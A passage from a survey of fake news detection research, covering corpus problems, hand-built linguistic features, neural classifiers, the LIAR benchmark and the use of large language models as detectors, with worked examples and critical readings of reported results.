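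Annotators can disagree even on simpler judgements. Torabi Asr and Taboada had two people decide how each of the 312 articles from Snopes related to its claim, and the two annotators disagreed on 146 (47%). Most often, one thought an article only gave background and the other thought it supported the claim. A third person had to settle these cases before anyone could attach a truth label to the article.

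### Pages and posts that disappear

BuzzFeed's journalists checked 2,282 posts, but Potthast and colleagues recovered only 1,627 articles, a loss they attribute to how quickly the publishers changed their websites. The losses were 46% for the left-wing publishers, 28% for the mainstream ones and 18% for the right-wing ones.

Torabi Asr and Taboada collected the articles separately and got 1,380. Their version has 14% fewer "mostly true" articles than that of Potthast and colleagues, but 26% fewer "mostly false" ones. The second difference is only 23 articles and may be chance, but it could plausibly be because fake news publishers sometimes shut down after someone exposes them, as *FakeNewsNet* notes. Researchers who collect the articles later may therefore miss the most blatant fakes, and two teams that say they used "the BuzzFeed data" may have tested their programs on different articles.

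Tweets disappear too, when users delete them or Twitter suspends an account. Twitter's rules limit what researchers can republish, so many corpora provide tweet IDs instead of full tweets, and anyone who downloads the tweets later gets only those that still exist. A program that relies on who shared an article then has less data than the original team's program had.

### Beyond English and American politics

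Nearly all the corpora described here are in English, and most are about the United States. Hornoiu mentions Spanish, Italian and Mandarin as exceptions in deception research, and Murayama lists two collections of Spanish news from the web.

Building an article-level corpus in a smaller language depends on fact-checkers who work in that language. *Methodology for Developing a Fact-Checked News Dataset in Norwegian Bokmål* describes Fakespeak-NOR, which combines the full text of Norwegian articles with verdicts on a five-step scale. All the verdicts come from Faktisk.no, the only fact-checking organisation in Norway. Researchers therefore can't compare its verdicts with another organisation's, and the corpus can't include stories that Faktisk.no decides not to check.

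## Classifiers built on word, grammar and discourse features

The first fake news classifiers used features that people chose by hand, from word counts to how the parts of a story fit together. Most of the experiments below date from 2015 to 2018, and neural networks have since replaced these classifiers in most research. The older classifiers are still worth studying because anyone can look up which features they relied on and get some idea of what they learned to recognise.

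### The idea that lying shows in the wording

Many of the features come from theories about how lying changes language. Potthast and colleagues trace the field back to the Undeutsch hypothesis of 1967, an idea from forensic psychology that memories of real experiences differ in content and quality from imagined events. It isn't obvious that this applies to news, which is seldom about the reporter's own experiences.

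Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues (2003), in *Lying Words*, turned such theories into predictions about word counts:

| Type of word | Examples | Predicted in lies | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person singular | I, me, my | Fewer | Liars distance themselves from what they say |
| Negative emotion | hate, worthless, enemy | More | Liars feel guilty |
| Exclusive words | but, except, without | Fewer | Saying what did not happen takes extra mental effort |
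| Motion verbs | walk, move, go | More | Simple actions are easy to string together |

They counted the words with LIWC, the program that Ott and colleagues later used on hotel reviews. LIWC looks up each word of a text in a dictionary, which then had more than 2,000 words in 72 categories, and reports the percentage of the text's words that fall in each category. If a 200-word statement contains "I", "me" or "my" eight times, its first-person score is 4%. The program ignores context, so it counts "hate" in "I don't hate him" as a negative emotion word.

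The team collected 568 true and false statements from 287 students in five studies. For each study, they fitted a logistic regression to the other four and tested it on the one left out:

| Study left out | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Opinions on abortion, on video | 59% |
| Opinions on abortion, typed | 59% |
| Opinions on abortion, handwritten | 67% |
| Descriptions of people the students liked or disliked | 53% |
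| Denials of stealing a dollar | 48% |

The last two results are no better than chance. In the theft study, the liars even used "I" slightly more than the truth-tellers. Newman and colleagues also report 67% accuracy on all the abortion statements, compared with 52% for human judges, but the 67% comes from an equation they fitted to those same statements. The three held-out results average about 61%.

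Later work didn't settle which cues are reliable. In *On lying and being lied to*, Hancock and colleagues (2008) analysed 242 transcripts of typed conversations and found that liars used more pronouns referring to other people, whereas the liars in Newman's study used fewer third-person pronouns. A review by DePaulo and colleagues, which Newman's team discusses, combined 12 estimates of how lying affects self-references. The average effect was almost exactly zero, but individual estimates ranged from a large decrease to a large increase. Newman's team argues that the estimates varied partly because researchers had counted different things as self-references.

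In news, the pronoun cue seems to reverse. Rashkin and colleagues found that "I" was about twice as common in articles from satire, hoax and propaganda sites as in trusted news, and "you" almost seven times as common. These are average counts per article, and the unreliable articles were about a third longer, but that is too little to explain a doubling. They suggest that editors at trustworthy outlets remove overly personal language. If so, "I" in a news article is a sign of light editing, and a sincere blogger would use it as often as a dishonest one.

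*What Does Fake Look Like?* (2021), a review of more than 30 studies, found good support for some cues in deceptive news, including negative emotion, sensational headlines and sources that readers can't trace. The evidence on punctuation and variety of vocabulary was mixed. According to the review, such studies usually assume intent without measuring it, so even the well-supported cues may indicate falsehood or a type of website rather than intent to deceive.

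### Turning words into numbers

Most of these classifiers start with n-grams, the sequences of n words that Ahmed used for both reviews and news. A classifier that uses only single words ignores their order, so it can't distinguish "doctors hide cure" from "cure doctors hide". Two-word sequences keep some of the order, but there are far more of them, and most are too rare for a program to learn much about.

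Raw counts give too much weight to words like "the". A common remedy is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", which favours words that are frequent in one article and rare in the corpus. For a word t in an article d:

TF(t, d) = occurrences of t in d / number of words in d

IDF(t) = log(N / n(t))

TF-IDF(t, d) = TF(t, d) × IDF(t)

N is the number of articles in the training corpus, and n(t) is the number that contain t. A word that appears in every article gets an IDF of log(1), which is zero.

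Take two invented five-word texts:

- A: "Shocking: doctors hide shocking cure."
- B: "Cure failed, doctors said Monday."

In this example, the training corpus has 1,000 articles and logarithms are base 10. "Shocking" is two of the five words in A and appears in 10 training articles, so its TF-IDF in A is 0.4 × log(1,000/10), or 0.8. The last column of the table shows weights that a logistic regression might have learned, where positive weights favor "fake".

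| Word | Training articles containing it | IDF | TF-IDF in A | TF-IDF in B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shocking | 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 3 |
| hide | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| cure | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| doctors | 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| failed | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Monday | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −3 |
| said | 500 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.06 | −5 |

With a constant of −0.5, the weighted sums are:

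z(A) = 2.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 2.5

z(B) = 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −1.3

The logistic function turns these into scores of 0.92 for A and 0.21 for B.

The weights are invented but plausible. In the classifier that Rashkin and colleagues trained on TF-IDF features, "washington" and "on monday" were among the strongest signs of trusted news, and "breaking" was among the strongest signs of a hoax. Such words reflect how an outlet writes, so text B would still score 0.21 if its author had made up the failed cure, the doctors and what they said.

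### Support vector machines

Three of the experiments below used a linear support vector machine, or SVM. It computes the same kind of sum as logistic regression:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

It flags an article if the sum is above zero. The difference is in how training finds the weights. Let y be 1 for a fake training article and −1 for a genuine one. Training looks for the weights and constant that minimise:

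½(w₁² + w₂² + …) + C × Σ max(0, 1 − y f(x))

The first part keeps the weights small, which leaves a wide gap between the two classes. The second part adds up a penalty for every training article that is on the wrong side of zero, or on the right side but less than 1 away from it. If text A, with a sum of 2.5, is fake and text B, with a sum of −1.3, is genuine, neither adds a penalty. A genuine text with a sum of −0.4 is on the right side but adds a penalty of 0.6. The constant C sets the balance between the two parts.

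An SVM outputs a sum, so researchers who want to predict the chance that an article is deceptive have to add a step that converts the sum into a probability.

### Grammar and readability

A program can add other measurements to the same list of features. Software called a tagger labels each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, and a parser works out how the words form phrases. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues counted the grammar rules a parser had used to analyze each sentence, such as "this noun phrase consists of an article and a noun".

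Readability formulas estimate how many years of schooling a text requires. One of the best known is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula gives text A a grade of 5.2 and text B a grade of 2.9, although they differ only by one extra syllable in A. It works better on longer passages, but it always measures the length of words and sentences, not whether the text makes sense.

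The type-token ratio measures how varied a text's vocabulary is by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. It is 0.8 for A, which repeats "shocking", and 1 for B. Writers repeat more words as a text gets longer, so a short article tends to have a higher ratio than a long one by the same person.

### Rhetorical structure in radio stories

Rhetorical structure theory divides a text into segments and names the relations between them, which word counts don't show. In "The council closed the bridge to repair a cable", the second segment gives the purpose of the first. The more important segment is called the nucleus and the other the satellite. An analyst joins segments into larger units until a single tree covers the whole text.

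Rubin and colleagues tested discourse features in 2015 on stories from the radio quiz "Bluff the Listener". Each episode has one true story and two invented ones on the same theme. The team expected the two kinds of story to differ in how often they used each discourse relation.

The features were unreliable even before training began, because the two analysts who labelled the relations by hand often disagreed. At first they chose from 33 relations and agreed only half the time. After discussing their differences, they agreed on 60% of a second set. The team then merged relations with similar meanings and dropped the rarest, leaving 18, which raised agreement over both sets to 69% (a kappa of 0.64).

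The final data had 132 stories, half of them invented. The team used 100 for training and 32 for testing, and tried two methods.

The first method treats each story as a point in a space with 18 dimensions, one for the frequency of each relation. The program finds the average position of the true training stories and of the invented ones, then assigns each new story to the nearer average. This method, which the team calls clustering, classified 20 of the 32 test stories correctly, or 63%. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 11% of the time.

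The second method was a logistic regression that used five relations. "Purpose", "restatement", "disjunction" and "solutionhood" (one part presents a problem and the other its solution) counted towards truth, and "condition" counted towards deception. It classified 18 of the 32 held-out stories correctly (56%), the same score as calling every story invented.

Rubin and colleagues suggest that the stories may have been a poor choice, partly because they were humorous and partly because even the true ones were unlikely enough to sound made up. News may also have too fixed a structure for lying to change it much. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it had only 32 test stories and used features that two trained analysts couldn't agree on.

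### Satire

In 2016, Rubin and colleagues studied satire, whose writers leave clues on purpose. They collected 360 articles, half satirical and half genuine. For the first 240, they paired each article from *The Onion* or *The Beaverton*, a Canadian satire site, with a *New York Times* or *Toronto Star* report on a similar subject. For example, they matched a *Beaverton* story about "invasive homo sapiens" at a forestry conference with a *Star* report about an invasive beetle.

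They started with TF-IDF values for single words and two-word sequences, and added five kinds of feature:

- **Absurdity:** whether the last sentence names people or places, and none of them appear earlier in the article.
- **Humour:** whether the first sentence is less closely related in meaning to the last than to any other, as in a joke with a punchline.
- **Grammar:** the frequencies of pronouns, adjectives and other parts of speech.
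- **Negative emotion:** the frequency of words such as "hate".
- **Punctuation:** the frequencies of commas, quotation marks and other marks.

The absurdity feature came from reading the articles. Satirists often end with a new joke, so the last line may introduce someone who has nothing to do with the story.

The team trained an SVM on 270 articles and tested it on the other 90:

| Features | Precision | Recall | F1 |
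|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF only | 78% | 87% | 82% |
| TF-IDF and humour | 80% | 87% | 83% |
| TF-IDF and negative emotion | 81% | 84% | 83% |
| TF-IDF and absurdity | 85% | 89% | 87% |
| TF-IDF and grammar | 93% | 82% | 87% |
| TF-IDF and punctuation | 93% | 82% | 87% |
| TF-IDF, absurdity, grammar and punctuation | 90% | 84% | 87% |
| All features | 88% | 82% | 87% |

The team names the combination with 90% precision and 84% recall as its best, but five rows have the same F1. With 45 satirical articles in the test set, that means 38 correct flags, 4 false alarms and 7 misses. TF-IDF alone found 39 but raised 11 false alarms, so the extra features mainly helped the classifier avoid flagging genuine articles.

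The team chose the test articles at random, so the program had probably trained on other articles from the same sites. Some of its success may therefore come from recognising *The Onion* rather than satire in general. But satire also has features a classifier can learn, such as long comic quotations and odd endings. An author who wants readers to believe a story has good reason to leave these out.

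### Headlines

*This Just In* (Horne and Adalı, 2017) compared genuine, fake and satirical news and found clearer differences between their headlines than between their articles. Fake headlines were longer, with more proper names and words in capitals, and fewer function words such as "the" and "of". One began "BREAKING BOMBSHELL: NYPD Blows Whistle on New Hillary Emails" and went on to list five alleged crimes. A genuine headline in the same collection was "Preexisting Conditions and Republican Plans to Replace Obamacare". Horne and Adalı conclude that fake news is aimed at people who don't read past the headline.

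They trained SVMs with four features each. For headlines these were the share of function words, the number of nouns, average word length and a readability score. For the body they were the number of nouns, the type-token ratio, the length and the number of quotations. The main corpus had 75 articles of each kind, and guessing would be right half the time:

| Comparison | Headline | Body |
|---|---|---|
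| Fake and genuine | 78% | 71% |
| Satirical and genuine | 75% | 91% |
| Satirical and fake | 55% | 67% |

A second corpus contained 36 genuine and 35 fake election stories that had been popular on Facebook. There, classifiers scored higher using the body text (77%) than using headlines (71%), the reverse of the first result. The advantage of headlines is therefore less certain than the first corpus suggests.

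Horne and Adalı chose the four features by comparing fake and real articles across the full dataset, including the articles they later used for testing, which tends to inflate accuracy. Their fake articles came from websites known for fake news. Potthast and colleagues object that the classifier may have learned to distinguish the websites rather than fake and real news, and that writers could easily manipulate features such as the number of quotations.

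Horne and Adalı write that fake articles are more repetitive, but in their results table fake articles have the higher type-token ratio, which means less repetition. The fake articles were shorter, so one would expect a higher ratio even if their writers were equally repetitive. *What Does Fake Look Like?* cites Horne and Adalı's paper for the claim that fake news has a less varied vocabulary, without mentioning the table.

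### Within one corpus and across two

Pérez-Rosas and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on one kind of fake news works on another. The fakes in their FakeNewsAMT corpus came from paid crowd workers, and those in their Celebrity corpus came from gossip sites and magazines. They trained linear SVMs on several groups of features and tested them first within each corpus, then by training on one corpus and testing on the other. Both corpora are half fake, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

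| Features | Within FakeNewsAMT | Within Celebrity | Trained on Celebrity, tested on FakeNewsAMT | Trained on FakeNewsAMT, tested on Celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 78% | 50% | 61% | 51% |
| Punctuation | 71% | 70% | Not reported | Not reported |
| LIWC categories | 70% | 67% | 60% | 61% |
| N-grams | 62% | 67% | Not reported | Not reported |
| All features | 74% | 73% | 56% | 51% |

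A classifier using all the features was right almost three-quarters of the time on the corpus it was trained on, but did little better than chance on the other. The one trained on FakeNewsAMT labeled nearly every celebrity article genuine. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues think different kinds of deception have different linguistic properties.

Another explanation is that the classifiers learned something other than deception. Readability was the best feature in FakeNewsAMT but useless in Celebrity, where both the real and the fake articles came from entertainment publications. One would expect this if readability separates FakeNewsAMT's professional writers from its amateurs.

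The emotional cues don't match Newman's predictions either. Fake stories in both corpora used more positive words than genuine ones, and the fake celebrity articles also used "I" more often.

The team also trained on five of the six topics in FakeNewsAMT and tested on the sixth. With all features, accuracy was between 75% and 85%, higher than the 74% from the ordinary test, even though an unfamiliar topic should be harder. This may be because every fake in the corpus is a rewritten genuine excerpt. In the ordinary test, a program may have trained on the genuine version of a fake it was tested on, and the shared words would then point to the wrong answer. Leaving out a whole topic removes both versions from training. These scores also don't rule out that the program was detecting the difference between professional and amateur writing, since crowd workers wrote the fakes on all six topics.

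Readability did much worse on some topics than on others, with 91% on politics but only 51% on sport.

For comparison, two people judged all the articles. On FakeNewsAMT, they were right 71% and 70% of the time, slightly below the program's 74%. On Celebrity, they were right 80% and 77% of the time, above the program's 73%.

### Cues that change with the topic

More recently, *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics* (Francis, 2024) examined these differences between topics in a much larger collection of 41,172 North American articles about the economy, entertainment, health, science and sport. Articles are labelled by publisher. The credible sources include Reuters and the *New York Times*, and the non-credible ones include Breitbart and satire such as *The Beaverton*.

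Francis measured 66 grammatical features in the first 400 words of each article. The largest difference was in economic news, where credible articles used verbs such as "say" and "claim" more often, by 1.2 standard deviations, probably because they quote more experts. In entertainment news, no feature differed by even half a standard deviation.

The direction of some cues depended on the topic. Adjectives were more common in non-credible articles about the economy but less common in non-credible articles about sport. Credible economic news was more narrative than non-credible economic news, while credible health news was less narrative than its non-credible counterpart. A classifier that learned from economic news to associate adjectives with non-credible articles would therefore have the wrong association for sport.

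Francis recommends adapting classifiers to each topic. That might raise accuracy, but the study did not train such a classifier to test this. It is unclear how much of the variation comes from the topics themselves. If different websites supplied the sports and economic articles, some of the variation could reflect those websites' habits.

### Partisan style and false stories

Potthast and colleagues ran the most informative of these experiments because they separated partisanship from falsehood. They used their BuzzFeed-Webis corpus of fact-checked articles from mainstream, left-wing and right-wing publishers.

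Their style features included short sequences of letters, function words and parts of speech, along with ten readability scores and the share of quoted words. The classifier was a random forest, which trains many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their votes. The tests of partisanship and falsehood used articles from publishers that were not in the training data. The satire test used Rubin and colleagues' 360 articles and a less strict split, in which the same sites could appear in both the training and test data.

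| Task | F1 of the style classifier | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| Telling hyperpartisan from mainstream news | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Telling satire from genuine news | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Telling fake from genuine news by partisan publishers | 0.46 | 0.56 |

The third task left out the mainstream publishers so that a program couldn't succeed by recognising partisan writing. The best style classifier flagged 49% of the fake articles and 41% of the genuine ones. Of the articles it flagged, 43% were fake, compared with 39% of all the articles in the test, so a flag was almost no evidence that an article was fake.

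Partisan articles on the left and right were also written in much the same style. A classifier trained only on right-wing and mainstream articles classified 74% of left-wing articles as right-wing. One trained only on left-wing and mainstream articles classified 66% of right-wing articles as left-wing.

A third test used unmasking, which repeatedly trains a classifier to separate two groups of texts and removes its most useful features after each round. If accuracy falls quickly, the groups differed in only a few ways. Accuracy fell fastest when separating left-wing from right-wing articles, which supports the idea that they share a style.

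Unmasking also suggested that fake news resembles genuine news more than either resembles satire, whereas Horne and Adalı had concluded that fake news is closer to satire. The two findings aren't directly comparable, because Horne and Adalı took their fakes from fake news websites, while most of Potthast's were partly true stories from partisan publishers.

### Why fabrication is harder to recognise than genre

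Satire and partisanship show in an article's wording, because an author can only mock the government or express outrage at it through words, and has no reason to hide doing either. Whether an article is fabricated depends on what happened and what the author knew. For example, the sentence "The minister resigned on Monday" has the same words, grammar and readability whether or not the minister resigned.

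A partisan or satirical tone also usually runs through the whole article, while a fabrication may consist of one invented figure in an otherwise accurate report. That figure will barely change features averaged over hundreds of words. This matters particularly for the BuzzFeed-Webis corpus, where most of the fake articles mix truth and falsehood.

Rashkin and colleagues trained several classifiers on quotations that PolitiFact had rated, and tested them on quotations from speakers who were not in the training data. The best classifiers reached an F1 of 0.56, averaged over true and false statements, compared with about 0.49 for random guessing. Full articles might offer more clues than these short quotations from public figures, but Potthast's team found a similarly small gain for articles.

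Deception may still leave a trace in news. Potthast and colleagues labeled articles for falsehood, so their experiment didn't test for intent, and finer features might reveal something that these missed. But the accuracies above 70% all come from comparisons in which the fake and genuine articles also differed in genre, publisher or type of author. When Potthast and colleagues removed the difference between partisan and mainstream publishers, the style classifier no longer separated fake articles from genuine ones.

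They propose having a program first pick out hyperpartisan articles by their style, then passing those to human fact-checkers. This could narrow the search for fakes, since nearly all the fakes in their corpus came from partisan publishers. Their classifier found 89% of the hyperpartisan articles, but it also flagged 38% of the mainstream ones. If a tenth of the articles reaching a newsroom were hyperpartisan, about four out of five flagged articles would be mainstream.

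## Neural networks and language models that read the article

The classifiers in the previous section could use only features that people had chosen in advance, such as the use of pronouns or punctuation. A neural network learns its own features from the words during training. But these features are long lists of numbers, and it is hard to find out what they measure.

Learned features seem to replace hand-made ones quite well. Oshikawa and colleagues point out that when Rashkin and colleagues added LIWC's word categories to their classifiers, the simpler ones improved a lot but the neural network did not. The network may still not have learned to recognise lying, since it was trained on the same publisher labels as the simpler classifiers.

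### From text to score

A word-count classifier that has learned a positive weight for "hide" applies it to text A from the previous section, "Shocking: doctors hide shocking cure," but not to the same text with "conceal" instead. Word embeddings solve this problem by giving every word a list of numbers, called a vector. Programs such as word2vec learn the vectors from large amounts of unlabelled text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors.

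Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the vector for "hide" is (0.9, 0.1), "conceal" is (0.8, 0.2) and "Monday" is (−0.7, 0.5). If a classifier has learned the weights 2 and −1, "hide" adds 1.7 to the score for "fake", "conceal" adds 1.4 and "Monday" subtracts 1.9. The classifier treats "conceal" much like "hide" even if "conceal" never occurred in its training articles.

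The simplest way to combine the vectors is to average them, but this ignores the order of the words. A convolutional network, or CNN, keeps some of the order by applying filters to short runs of words. A filter is a set of weights that turns the vectors in a run into one number. Text A has four pairs of neighbouring words, so a two-word filter produces four numbers, and the network keeps only the highest. Wang's CNN for the LIAR corpus had 128 filters for each of three lengths (two, three and four words), so it reduced every statement to 384 numbers.

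A recurrent network goes through the words in order and updates a memory after each one. The usual type is the LSTM, short for "long short-term memory". For each number c in the memory, it computes:

new c = f × old c + i × candidate

The network calculates f, i and the candidate from the current word and its previous output. If the old value is 0.6, f is 0.9, i is 0.5 and the candidate is 0.8, the new value is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.94. A low f removes most of what earlier words contributed, and a low i limits the effect of the current word.

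Attention lets some words count for more than others. The network gives each word a score e, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the words' vectors h:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σ exp(eₖ)

s = Σ αᵢhᵢ

If "hide" scores 2, "cure" scores 1 and the other three words of text A score 0, "hide" gets 56% of the weight, "cure" gets 21% and the others get about 8% each. *Fake News Detection Through Multi-Perspective Speaker Profiles* (Long, Lu and colleagues, 2017) makes the scores also depend on the speaker and the topic, so the same word can get more weight in one politician's statement than in another's.

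A transformer consists mainly of attention layers. Each layer mixes information from all the words into every word's vector, so "cure" ends up with a different vector in a story about cancer than in one about ham. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the transformer researchers use most for this task. Its developers pretrained it on Wikipedia and books by blanking out words and adjusting the weights until it could fill them in. Researchers can then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of labelled articles.

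A fine-tuned BERT scores an article in five steps:

1. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and cuts it off at a fixed length.
2. Each token gets a vector.
3. The attention layers update the vectors.
4. A final layer turns a vector for the whole text into two sums, one for "fake" and one for "genuine".
5. A function called softmax turns the sums into probabilities. With 1.9 for "fake" and −0.4 for "genuine", the score is e^1.9 / (e^1.9 + e^−0.4), or 0.91.

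The first step can discard most of an article. *Bad Actor, Good Advisor* (Hu, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) used a limit of 170 tokens. The mainstream articles in the BuzzFeed-Webis corpus average 692 words, so a classifier with this limit would drop at least three-quarters of an article of that length, including any fabricated claims near the end.

Fine-tuning takes little work compared with designing a network. In *Fake News Detection as Natural Language Inference* (Yang, Niven and Kao, 2019), a Chinese version of BERT reached 86.7% accuracy after only three passes through the training data, the same accuracy as a combination of ten other networks. Despite the paper's title, the task was a form of stance detection, in which the program compared other headlines with those of known fakes.

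### What LIAR shows about text and speakers

LIAR, the corpus of short statements rated by PolitiFact, has the longest record of published results. These are accuracies over its six ratings:

| Model | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commonest rating | None | 20.8% |
| SVM (Wang) | Statement | 25.5% |
| CNN (Wang) | Statement | 27.0% |
| CNN (Wang) | Statement and all speaker details | 27.4% |
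| LSTM (Long and colleagues) | Statement | 24.5% |
| LSTM (Long and colleagues) | Statement and speaker's party | 24.6% |
| LSTM (Long and colleagues) | Statement and speaker's record | 36.8% |
| LSTM with attention (Long and colleagues) | Statement and full speaker profile | 41.5% |
| LSTM (Kirilin and Strube) | Statement, profile and a larger record | 45.7% |

The speaker's record counts how often PolitiFact had given that person each rating below "true". Adding it raised the LSTM's accuracy by 12 percentage points, while attention on its own added only one. Kirilin and Strube then gained another four points with *Speaker2Credit*, a larger table of politicians' ratings. Most of the rise in accuracy from 27% to 46% therefore came from information about the speaker. A program that relies on this information will rate an accurate statement as less likely to be true if the speaker has a bad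 record, and it has little information to use when the speaker is new.

Some of the gain may not be genuine, because a speaker's record includes the statement being rated, which reveals part of the answer unless users subtract it first. Long and colleagues don't mention doing so. If PolitiFact has rated a person only once, and the record shows one "false", the answer is "false". LIAR has 3,341 speakers, with fewer than four statements each on average, so this could happen often. When Wang added the record to the CNN, accuracy fell to 24.1%. That difference is a reason to doubt the LSTM's gain, but it doesn't prove that the LSTM benefited from the leak, because the two networks also combined the information differently.

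Oshikawa and colleagues report that Karimi and colleagues reached 34.8%, partly by giving their program the reports that PolitiFact's staff had written to justify the ratings. Such a program can't work on a statement that nobody has checked yet.

With the text alone, larger models have hardly helped. In *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025) trained nine kinds of classifier on the statements. The highest accuracy was 26.2% over six ratings. When they merged the ratings into "fake" and "real", a linear SVM reached 62.4%, while an earlier study reported 62% for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. Always answering "real" would be right about 56% of the time. One classifier, XGBoost, was right on 99.9% of its training statements but only 24.9% of the test statements, so it had memorised the training statements and learned little that applied to new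 ones.

Oshikawa and colleagues also list a two-class result of 96.2% for LIAR. This is so far above 62% that the two experiments probably differed in more than the model.

Hasan and colleagues conclude that programs need outside knowledge to do better. This seems right for LIAR, because an 18-word statement rarely contains evidence that it is false. Articles offer more text, so programs may be able to classify them more accurately. The programs in this table predict PolitiFact's rating, not whether the speaker was lying.

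### Asking a large language model for a verdict

A large language model (LLM) can judge an article pasted into its prompt without any labelled examples. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) uses the question "Is this news article fake or real?" and asks for a one-word answer. An LLM gives every possible next token a number, so the researchers take the numbers for "fake" and "real" and apply softmax, as in the last step for BERT. If the numbers are 14.2 and 13.0, the score for "fake" is 0.77.

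They also fine-tune the model on labelled articles, so its score estimates the chance that an article is labelled "fake". Without fine-tuning, 0.77 is only the chance that the model will answer "fake" rather than "real". This may not match how often such articles are fake, and it is unclear whether "fake" in the question means false or deceptive. A user could ask about the author's intent instead, as some methods in the section after next do.

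Early attempts had mixed results. *FakeGPT* (2023) found that ChatGPT did better with a prompt that drew its attention to reasons for thinking news fake, but performed well only on some datasets. Hu and colleagues ran a more careful comparison between GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and a fine-tuned BERT. They used Weibo21, a Chinese corpus, and the celebrity articles from FakeNewsNet, and trained BERT on older articles than the ones in the test. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for fake articles and the F1 for genuine ones:

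| Method | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question only | 0.676 | 0.568 |
| GPT-3.5, told to think step by step | 0.677 | 0.666 |
| GPT-3.5, with four labelled examples | 0.725 | 0.697 |
| GPT-3.5, with examples and their reasoning | 0.681 | 0.702 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.753 | 0.765 |

Even in its best English run, GPT-3.5 was right 81.3% of the time, no better than calling every article genuine. But BERT's advantage may come from recognizing an article's source rather than from detecting falsity better. Most of the genuine celebrity articles come from E! Online, and fine-tuning gives a classifier thousands of chances to learn that site's style, while an LLM gets only four examples.

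### Using the model's reasons instead of its verdict

Hu and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5's explanations were often better than its verdicts. In one case it wrongly classified a story about an athlete's surgery as real, but when they asked about specific aspects, its responses mentioned that photos of real operations don't usually become public and that the wording was emotional.

Among 1,000 of the model's explanations, most discussed the article's wording or whether the story was plausible. About a fifth relied on facts the model had supposedly learned, and its verdicts on those articles were less accurate, with a macro F1 of about 0.63. For example, it accepted a false report that China had lowered the marriage age to 18, wrongly stating that 18 was already the legal age.

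A majority vote among BERT, GPT-3.5 judging the wording and GPT-3.5 judging plausibility scored 0.735 in Chinese and 0.724 in English, lower than BERT alone. But for most articles at least one of the three was right, and a program that could always pick the right one would score 0.908 in Chinese and 0.878 in English.

The team therefore built a network called ARG that learns when to use the LLM's reasons:

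1. GPT-3.5 writes one analysis of the article's wording and another of its plausibility.
2. One BERT model turns the article into vectors, and a second does the same for the analyses.
3. Attention layers relate each analysis to the article.
4. Small networks estimate how useful each analysis is and set its weight. In training, an analysis counts as useful if it led GPT-3.5 to the right verdict.
5. The program adds up the weighted vectors for the article and the two analyses, and a final layer turns the result into a score.

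ARG scored 0.784 in Chinese and 0.790 in English, about three points above BERT. Roughly half of that gain came just from giving BERT the analyses, since a version that simply joined the vectors scored 0.767 and 0.777.

Hu and colleagues also trained a cheaper version to imitate ARG without consulting an LLM. It scored 0.771 and 0.778. On the Chinese data, sending only the 23% of articles with its least confident predictions to the full version gave the same score as using the full version for every article. *FactGuard* (2025), in which the LLM also extracts an article's topic and main content, reports better results than ARG on the same two corpora.

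Hu and colleagues define the task as finding "inaccurate and intentionally misleading" news, but the labels for their English articles record only a gossip-checking site's verdict or who published the article. Although the analyses of wording could in principle help detect deception, in ARG they count as useful when they help predict those labels.

### Small trained models against large untrained ones

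GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but small fine-tuned models still do well against much larger ones. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, collected about 316,000 fact-checked claims and had three LLMs write step-by-step reasons for calling each one real or fake. They selected 200,000 of these explanations and used them to fine-tune small language models, which they call LonsRex. The table gives accuracies on four test sets:

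| Model | GossipCop++ | PolitiFact++ | MultiDis | EUDisinfo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling everything real | 50% | 67% | 74% | 67% |
| LonsRex, 4 billion parameters | 68% | 87% | 92% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65% | 89% | 89% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64% | 82% | 85% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63% | 87% | 87% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58% | 57% | 66% | 65% |

The small model beat DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than 20 times its size, on three of the four sets. This is mainly evidence that training on the task helps, since the larger models were not trained on it. Fine-tuning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average over accuracy and F1 from 62 to 82.

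gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that writes out long chains of reasoning before answering, did worst. On three of the sets it was less accurate than calling everything real, because it labelled too many genuine items fake. Wang and colleagues attribute this to "over-verification", meaning that the model makes many checks and one bad result tends to decide the verdict. If each check independently had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, three checks would mislabel 14% of genuine articles and ten would mislabel 40%. The explanation fits the reported step counts, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it by limiting how many checks the model could make.

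They also measured how much each step of an explanation contributes to the verdict. To do this, they removed the step and recorded how far the probability of the verdict fell:

Δ = log P(verdict | claim, all steps) − log P(verdict | claim, all steps but this one)

In explanations that reached the right verdict, about 43% of the steps had a negative Δ, meaning that removing the step made the verdict more likely. The measurement used a smaller model than the ones that wrote the explanations, so it doesn't show how the original models reached their answers. Still, an editor can't assume that every step in a convincing explanation supports the verdict.

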